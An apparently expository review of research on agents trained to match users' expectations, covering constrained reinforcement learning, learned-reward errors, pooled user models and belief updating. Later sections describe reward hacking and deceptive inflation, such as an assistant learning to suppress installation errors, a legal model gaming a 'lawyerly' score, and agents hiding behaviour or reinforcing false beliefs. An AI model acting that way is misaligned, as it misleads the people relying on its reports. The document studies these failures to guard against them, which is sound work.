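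In the first task, a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The assumed user doesn't know these areas are dangerous, but thinks some boxes on the floor are fragile and expects the robot to avoid them. An agent trained on the task reward took the shortest path and pushed a box out of the way. An agent trained on $u_H$ and another trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards. The constrained agent reached the goal and avoided the boxes and the hazards.

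This shows that the constraint works, but the other three agents were easy to beat because they received no information about the hazards and so had no reason to avoid them. The weighted-sum agent also wasn't exactly Gong and Zhang's method, because it left out the entropy terms and used a different learning algorithm. Its training was unstable even with $\lambda = 2$, the best weight Hanni and colleagues found.

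The second task allows a fairer comparison because every agent had the same safety limit. A robot has to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and it can press two buttons on the way. The task reward gives points for reaching the goal and pressing the buttons, and subtracts points for moving away from the goal. The assumed user expects the robot to press both buttons first, so Hanni and colleagues set $u_H$ to the task reward without that penalty. They required a task return of at least 0 and allowed an average safety cost of up to 2.5.

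| Agent | Behaviour | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises $u_H$ with only the safety limit | Presses both buttons | Poor |
| Adds the rewards with $\lambda = 3$, with only the safety limit | Presses the nearer button, wanders at random | Poor |
| Maximises $u_H$ with both limits | Presses the nearer button | Clearly better |

The task limit made the agent with both limits skip the button that would have taken it too far from the goal, so the agent did only half of what the user expected. It is unknown whether a real user would find pressing one button more expected than pressing none, or just puzzling. The hand-written $u_H$ also isn't a sum of log-probabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method would work with rewards learned from people's answers.

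Hanni and colleagues say that limits are easier to set than $\lambda$, because the agent may deviate as long as its return stays above 0. That is fair when the return has an obvious meaning, as in the ice-and-sand example, where a return of 8 means arriving in 80% of runs. In the button task, 0 is just the point where bonuses and penalties cancel, and adding a small reward to each step would shift that point. The designers still have to find out what returns are possible before they can choose a sensible limit.

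The last experiment used a UR5, an industrial robot arm, to help set a dining table. Its task was to put a cup anywhere on the table, but the user expected it close by, and a glass was in the way. An empty plastic bottle was used in place of the glass. The object positions were fixed in advance, so this was a small planning problem with a physical robot rather than a test of continuous control.

An agent trained on the task reward put the cup down beside the glass, and one trained on $u_H$ knocked the glass over while reaching past it. The agent that added the two rewards picked up the glass, moved it aside and then placed the cup near the user. The agent with both limits gently pushed the glass aside and placed the cup in the same spot with less movement. Hanni and colleagues count the last two behaviours as explicable. A person at the table might be more startled by a robot that pushes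 a full glass than by one that lifts it, but the researchers did not ask anyone about this.

### What an average limit allows

The agent that must average 8 points takes the ice in two runs out of three. It takes the sand in the rest and gets stuck in half of those, or one run in six overall. Each run earns either 10 points or nothing, so the agent meets the limit only as an average over many runs.

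That may be good enough for a delivery robot, but it often isn't for a safety cost, because an average of 2.5 can mean nine runs that cost nothing and a tenth that costs 25. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees safety only in expectation. They suggest adding *shielding*, in which a separate program blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them, or replacing the average cost with a measure of risk. The per-state rule in their 2024 paper is stricter about what the agent chooses, but it too averages over the results of each action, and an agent that always takes the ice still slips in one run out of 20.

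Limits can also conflict. No policy in the example can average more than 9.5, so a required return of 9.6 is impossible to meet, and a strict safety limit can make even a modest return impossible. The designers then have to lower the required return, and Hanni and colleagues say it is challenging to decide by how much. They also note that each additional limit makes the formula more complicated.

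Once the agent meets its limits, the task reward no longer affects what it does. If the sand works 90% of the time, crossing it earns 9 points, which is above the required 8, so the agent has no reason to choose the ice even occasionally. If a user had no expectations about speed, the agent would have no reason to arrive sooner than the limit requires. A weighted sum, by contrast, always gives the agent some incentive to do its task better.

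This also makes the constrained method more dependent on the quality of $u_H$. Gong and Zhang found their learned function too uncertain to guide the policy alone, so they added it to the engineered reward. Hanni and colleagues make the learned function the main objective and require only a minimum engineered reward. The obvious next experiment is to learn $u_H$ from people's comparisons, train one agent with each method, and choose $\lambda$ so that both earn the same task return. New users could then say which agent behaves more as they expected.

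## What goes wrong when the learned model or the user is mistaken

If new users find the trained agent surprising or see it do something dangerous, the learned model may be wrong about what users expect, or the users may be wrong about the world. More feedback can help only with the first problem. If users falsely believe that brakes work well on sleet, another thousand comparisons will only make the model reproduce that belief more accurately. Users may also see only part of what the agent does, so its behaviour can seem to match their expectations when it doesn't.

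### Behaviour that nobody judged

A learned model can be accurate on average and still mislead the agent badly, because an agent that searches for high scores also finds the behaviour that the model overrates most. Suppose the model for the ice-and-sand task is wrong about only one behaviour, circling at the start, which appears in one of 1,000 training clips. Users find circling very unexpected, with a true $u_H$ of −8, but the network predicts −0.2, slightly higher than the −0.33 for crossing the sand and arriving. The model's average error over the clips is only 7.8/1,000, or 0.0078. But an agent that maximises the learned value circles in every run, so the model's average error over the agent's behaviour is 7.8.

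Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this pattern in three simulated robot tasks. They fitted reward functions to 52,326 comparisons that a program answered using a known reward. The comparisons were about preferences, but the same fitting method is used for expectations.

| Task | Correct on test comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
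|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The model learned to reward movement further in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, so it favoured moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot arm folded up and spun because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so the fault lay in the reward, not the policy training.

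Noisy answers made the problem worse without lowering test accuracy much. Some models that were right on 99.5% of validation comparisons led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and were right on 98.5%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a similar gap with language models. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was much less useful than accuracy on examples from the training task for predicting which reward model would train a better language model.

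The same thing can happen if the learned model mixes expectation with something else. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is what the designers wanted to learn and $s$ is a feature that happened to go with it in the data. For explicability, $q$ could be how expected a behaviour is and $s$ how much users like it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7. A route that scores 0.9 for expectedness and 0.2 for liking gets 0.69, while one that scores 0.6 and 1.0 gets 0.72, so the agent takes the less expected route. If most training clips were either both expected and liked or neither, the designers would hardly notice the mixture in the test accuracy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for a small example that even slightly confusing what people value in itself with what they value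 as a step towards it can lead to severe misalignment.

A warning sign is that the agent's learned score keeps rising while it spends more and more time in situations that are rare in the clips. Designers can then ask users about the new behaviour and refit the model. They can also keep the agent close to behaviour that users have judged, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, put on a mathematical footing. They start from a *base policy* and assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ over the steps that this policy takes. If an agent then switches to another policy,

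$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{learned gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spend their time. It is the sum of $\mu^2/\mu_{\text{base}}$ over all steps, minus 1, where $\mu$ is the share of time a policy spends on a step.

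With a correlation of 0.9, an agent that moves from an 80/20 split between two options to a 60/40 split has a $\chi^2$ of 0.25 and needs a learned gain of more than 0.22 to be sure of a true gain. An agent that always does what the base policy did 1% of the time has a $\chi^2$ of 99 and needs a learned gain of more than 4.3. Small shifts towards a higher score are therefore fairly safe, but an action that users almost never saw needs a very high score to justify it.

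Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted a penalty of this kind from the learned reward in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and language model training, and got a higher true reward than with the usual penalties in all four. But Tien and colleagues had tried a related penalty, and their agent did even worse because it learned to exploit the penalty as well. The design of the penalty therefore matters, and nobody appears to have tried either version with a learned model of users' expectations.

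The base policy is also hard to choose for an explicable agent. If the clips come from an agent trained only on its task, staying close to them preserves behaviour that users may have found odd. Designers could instead build the base policy from the clips that users called more expected, but the agent would then be slower to discover anything like the drone's zigzag.

### One model for many users

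Suppose a drone can pass a tree on the left, on the right or over the top. Half of its users mostly expect it to go left, and half mostly expect it to go right. The designers put everybody's comparisons together and fit one model:

| Route | Group A expects | Group B expects | Average of the groups | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 31% |
| Over the top | 25% | 25% | 25% | 38% |
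| Right | 5% | 70% | 37.5% | 31% |

The model ranks going over the top first, although this is nobody's first choice and comes last in the average. Group A calls it more expected than going left in only 26% of comparisons, but group B does so in 83%, because left is the route group B expects least. Across both groups, the figure is 55%. Learning from comparisons therefore favours a compromise that every user finds tolerable, which may be what designers want for a drone that many people watch at once but is a poor result for a drone that belongs to one person.

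Users can disagree like this even if they want the same things. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes two paths, one better for an agent that makes no mistakes and the other better for an agent that does. Which one people prefer depends on how capable they think the agent is. When the researchers primed participants to change these beliefs, the participants' preferences changed significantly. Users' answers about what they expect of an agent probably depend on such beliefs even more directly.

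Pooling users' answers is probably the problem if each user answers consistently when shown a pair again but users contradict each other, or if the model predicts close to 50% on pairs about which each user is sure. The designers can then fit a model for each group and ask a new user a few questions to find out which model applies. In the example, a user who answers "left" to "left or right?" has a 93% probability of belonging to group A, and a second independent answer of "left" raises this to 99.5%. But real groups are rarely so distinct, and each extra model needs its own answers, which a small group may not be able to supply. In Gong and Zhang's study, for example, only two drivers didn't trust the brakes.

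### Expectations that change during the task

A surrogate reward that depends only on the current state and action gives the same step the same value however much the user has seen. In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, Hanni and Zhang let the user learn from the agent's behaviour. They start with a list of models that the user might have in mind and a probability for each. After every action, they raise the probability of the models that would explain it. The explicability score of a plan is the average, over its steps, of how likely the user was to expect each action just before it happened:

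$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_M b_t(M)\, P(a_t \mid M, s_t),$$

where $b_t(M)$ is the user's belief in model $M$ at step $t$.

Their main example is a taxi that collects four guests. Distant guests pay more, so the taxi should collect them if traffic is light. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that traffic is light, and thinks the taxi would collect a nearby guest with probability 10% in light traffic and 70% in heavy traffic. (These numbers are invented, and the update is simpler than theirs.) The observer then expects the first guest to be nearby with probability 22%. After seeing the taxi collect a nearby guest, the observer is only 36% sure that traffic is light, so the probability of a second nearby guest rises to 48%, and that of a third to 65%. A fixed surrogate would assign 22% each time and penalise the taxi for three big surprises when there was only one.

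Hanni and Zhang split 60 people into three groups of 20 and showed each group a different schedule. They told everyone it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but traffic was heavy.

| Schedule | Payoff | Explicability score | What observers came to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the taxi | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed |
| Fits the first expectation | −2.4 | 0.161 | Traffic is light |
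| Allows for changing beliefs | 4.2 | 0.143 | Traffic is heavy |

This is good evidence that people revise their beliefs within a few steps, but weaker evidence that the last schedule was explicable, because the researchers calculated the scores with their own formula. Participants reported their beliefs about the traffic and how demanding the task was. They found the last schedule less demanding than the taxi's best one (p = 0.016), and perhaps than the one that fitted their first expectation (p = 0.064).

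The method also needs a list of possible user models that includes the right one, and it assumes that the user watches every action. The traffic example has only two models, but four facts that the user might not know give 16. In a simulated block-stacking task with 16 models, the estimated belief moved only slowly towards the truth because most of the models predicted the same actions.

Designers without such a list can look for changing expectations by checking whether the surrogate makes more mistakes on clips from later in a task. If it does, they can give the network some of the history as an extra input, such as how often the user has already seen the agent avoid a distant guest. They would then need to show many more clips, in order, because the same step can have different values depending on that history.

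### Watching an agent that is still learning

Gong and Zhang's program collects comparisons while the agent is training, so users see a lot of behaviour that the agent is only trying out. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, looked at how people interpret such behaviour. They went back to an existing set of 816 statements by people who had watched agents learn, and found three common misreadings:

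- People took exploration for aimlessness, with comments such as "The robot is not learning here at all".
- They overlooked gradual improvement. One person put a success down to an accidental movement, and another thought that the robot had learned something and then lost it again.
- They thought the agent had its priorities wrong, for example that avoiding furniture was its main goal.

Hilpert and colleagues conclude that people seem to judge learning by visible success, although an agent often learns most when it appears to be failing. They studied people who teach robots, not explicability, but mistaking a robot's movements for random ones would also damage a surrogate. A user who thinks the robot moves at random has no reason to expect one direction more than another. The user's comparisons then come out near 50%, and the network learns that nothing the robot does is especially surprising.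 This may explain answers that look random for early clips but not for later ones.

Hilpert and colleagues propose showing people when the agent is learning. Their signal, Insight, uses the *temporal-difference error*, which is the difference between the value that the agent had predicted for a step and its new estimate after taking it:

$$\delta_t = (r_t + \gamma Q_{t+1}) - Q_t, \qquad \text{Insight}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\delta_{t-i}|.$$

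Here $Q_t$ is the agent's estimate of the reward that will follow from the action it takes at step $t$. Insight is the average size of the last few errors, so it is high when the estimates are changing a lot, whether they are becoming more or less accurate.

The test used a simulated cleaning robot in an 8×8 grid with dirt to clean and vases to avoid. The insight signal rose sharply before the robot's rewards visibly improved, then faded as its behaviour settled. It was highest when the robot hit a vase. No users saw the signal, so we don't know whether they would understand it. It might also mislead them in a less orderly task. For example, small, unpredictable gusts of wind would keep a drone's errors above zero even after it had nothing left to learn.

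For explicability, it may be simpler to tell users whether they are watching an agent early in training or a fully trained one, and to give more weight to answers about the fully trained one. But a fully trained agent's behaviour varies less, so the surrogate learns less from its clips about other kinds of behaviour.

### When the user is wrong about the world

A model that copies the user perfectly also copies the user's mistakes. This is why, in Gong and Zhang's driving study, the agent that learned only from comparisons braked on sleet. To find such mistakes, designers can ask users to predict outcomes and compare their predictions with what happens. If users expect nine hard stops out of ten to end safely but only three do in the simulator, an agent that does what they expect will have accidents.

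Defenders of explicable agents can reply that the engineered reward and the safety limits are there to guard against this. In the driving study, adding the engineered reward made the car change lane. The protection also extends a little to hazards the designers didn't foresee, because anything that stops the agent from reaching its goal lowers its task reward. For example, an agent that gets stuck in the sand loses its points for arriving.

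But the agent isn't penalised for a hazard that harms someone else without slowing the agent down, unless somebody has specified that hazard. Suppose the designers set a minimum distance to the car in front, and the user expects hard braking. On sleet, the car behind may be unable to stop. If the designers forgot about that car, the agent can brake hard, stay within every limit, do what its user expects and still cause a crash. Laidlaw and colleagues note more generally that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints.

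The gaps in the constraints are also unlikely to be random. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) note in *Expectation Alignment* that people may leave out states they think are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. A false belief can therefore affect both what people expect and what they forget to forbid. The driving study nearly had this problem, because its engineered reward was based on ratings from the same people who trusted the brakes. But they happened to give the most weight to the distance from the car in front, which was what mattered on sleet.

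### Asking the user

Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the agent should look for such gaps and ask about them. They use "expectations" to mean the outcomes a user wants, such as states the agent should reach or avoid. Their work is therefore closer to preferences than to explicability, though it starts from the same two models. The user writes a reward that would lead to the right outcomes if the agent worked as the user believes, but it can lead to other outcomes if the agent works differently.

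In their simplest example, one switch takes the agent to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the user has mixed up the switches. Any reward that the user would accept makes the agent press the wrong switch, and any reward that makes it press the right switch looks wrong to the user. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this to prove that there may be no reward function that works in both models. An agent that learned the user's reward perfectly would therefore still fail. It has to work out which outcome the user had in mind, which it does as follows:

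1. Using the user's model, it considers the best policies for the reward that the user wrote.
2. It lists the states that none of these policies visits, which may be forbidden, and those that all of them visit, which may be required.
3. Using its own model, it looks for a policy that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second.
4. If there is no such policy, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict, corrects the lists and tries again.

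In the ice-and-sand task, a user who only said "reach the goal" expects the agent to take the sandy road. The squares on the icy road therefore go on the first list and those on the sandy road on the second. If the agent knows that it can't get through the sand, no policy satisfies both lists, so it asks whether it has to stay off the ice and whether it has to cross the sand, neither of which the user had mentioned. The method is attractive because it can bring up a hazard that nobody named.

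In simulated tests on five kinds of grid, the agent asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, with the most on a grid of 121 squares. A simplified version of an earlier method, which treats the written reward as evidence of a single true reward, asked no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan guarantee that their method violates none, but only if the agent knows the user's model exactly and the user plans perfectly and answers correctly. In the tests, a program answered the agent's questions by looking up the right answers.

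A real user may answer wrongly because of the same belief that caused the conflict. Someone who thinks the agent slips on ice may well tell it to stay off the ice. The agent would probably do better to ask, "I can cross the ice safely 95 times out of 100. Do you mind if I take it?", but then it is explaining as well as asking.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the agent knows the user's model. It covers wishes that users don't mention because they think the agent will fulfil them whatever it does. For example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum, expecting to walk past certain landmarks on the way, but the agent knows about the metro, which goes under all of them.

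Tulli and colleagues call a state that every successful route must pass through a *bottleneck*. Their agent has a set of models that the user might hold, collects the bottlenecks from all of them, and works out which combinations it could visit. It first asks about the bottlenecks that it can't visit. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order minimises the expected number of questions. On 8×8 grids, the agent asked about 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 if it asked about every bottleneck, although it saved no questions on a map divided into four rooms. These users were simulated too, and the paper names studies with people as the next step.

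Neither method can use a surrogate reward in place of the user's model, so designers would first have to learn the user's beliefs separately. The agent can also ask only about what is in its description of the world. If that description leaves out the car behind, the agent will never ask about it.

### When the user sees only part of what happens

In the cases so far, the user sees everything the agent does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what an agent learns from people's preferences when they see only part of its behaviour. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

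Suppose that half of all installations fail. A success is worth 10 to the user, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 because it is harder to fix, and a skipped installation 0. The user thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, so a silent log looks worth 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value to the user |
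|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hides errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 4.6 |

Training on the user's feedback therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. It would not do this if the user believed that at least half of all silent logs left out a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the agent gets a better evaluation by making the user overestimate it more. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, where the agent gives up real value to stop the user from underestimating it. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details the user doesn't want to read, just to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happens fully determines what the user sees, and training leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, then that policy must show at least one of these failures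 compared with an optimal one.

Their experiments used simulated users, but they cite two 2024 studies of language models (Denison et al.; Wen et al.) as evidence that training on human feedback can produce such deception when evaluators see only part of the behaviour or have little time. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a related case in a model trained to answer legal questions. A score for how lawyerly its answers looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Because the model was trained on an automatic reward, this result shows what optimising a stand-in can do but doesn't show how people respond.

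All of this evidence concerns approval or other measures of quality. Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent trained on expectation comparisons learns to hide things, but there is good reason to worry that it would, because explicability is defined only by what the user can observe. A drone that has to make a strange detour could raise its score by making it behind a building. A learned model of the user's expectations that ignored the detour would be accurate, since the user wouldn't be surprised, and no amount of feedback from people on the ground would correct the drone's behaviour. This differs from the case where an agent hides an error from someone who evaluates its work, because there the learned reward is wrong about what that person values.

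One way to detect concealment is to show one group of people only what the user can see of the agent's behaviour, and a second group all of it. If the second group finds the behaviour much more surprising, the agent is benefiting from what the user can't see.

For preferences, Lang and colleagues propose a remedy that takes the user's limited view into account. The program works out what the user probably believed after seeing the log, then looks for values that, combined with those beliefs, would explain the feedback. In four simulated test cases, the corrected version found the best policy in three and standard training in none, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. The remedy can't resolve cases where different outcomes look identical to the user. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so feedback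 can't show how much the user would mind the suppression. The program also has to know what users believe, a difficulty Lang and Forré later tried to reduce by describing beliefs in terms of a few features.

For expectations, this correction isn't enough, because the model may already be right. Designers have to decide that some things should count even if the user can't see them. They could show people a replay of the complete behaviour, ask what would have surprised them, and add a penalty for whatever people say they would have wanted to know. But if designers count everything, the drone will also avoid harmless movements that nobody would notice, making its behaviour less efficient for no benefit. So they again need a list of what matters, which may again have gaps.

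### Conforming to a false belief

An agent can mislead a user who sees everything by doing what the user expects. In the taxi study, the schedule that matched what people first expected left them believing that traffic was light. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth. One could object that the taxi did not cause this false belief, since people already held it before the taxi moved.

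That objection leaves out what people learn from watching. The observer is 80% sure that traffic is light, and thinks the taxi would collect a distant guest with probability 0.9 in light traffic and 0.3 in heavy traffic. After seeing the taxi collect one distant guest, the observer is 92% sure, and after three, 99%. The taxi made the observer nearly certain because its objective included behaving as expected. Whether or not this counts as deception, the observer is now worse informed than before watching the taxi.

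The harm depends on what the user does with the mistaken belief. Someone who only watches the taxi loses little. But a driver who sees their car brake safely on sleet, as they expected, may brake the same way when driving manually. The agent also removes the evidence that could have corrected the driver, so later comparisons will keep confirming the surrogate.

Allowing for changing beliefs does not solve this problem. In the taxi study, the misleading schedule had the highest explicability score of the three, even though the formula accounted for what observers would learn. The method rejected that schedule only because it lost money. If driving in heavy traffic had been cheaper, the method could have chosen it. The formula rewards an agent for matching what the user comes to expect, even if that expectation rests on a false belief.

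This is a strong argument for explaining. If the taxi told people that traffic was heavy and they believed it, it could follow its own best schedule and earn 5.2 instead of the 4.2 it earned with the compromise. When there is no time to explain first, as when a car has to avoid a collision in sleet, it can take the safe action and explain afterwards. Conforming to the user's expectations may still be kinder if the false belief is harmless and the explanation is long, but it is hard to defend if the user is likely to act on the belief.

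An explanation also makes the surrogate out of date, because it was trained on answers from people who hadn't heard the explanation. The designers would need new comparisons from people who have. Otherwise the car will tell its driver that the brakes are unreliable on sleet, then keep braking because the old model predicts that the driver expects it to.
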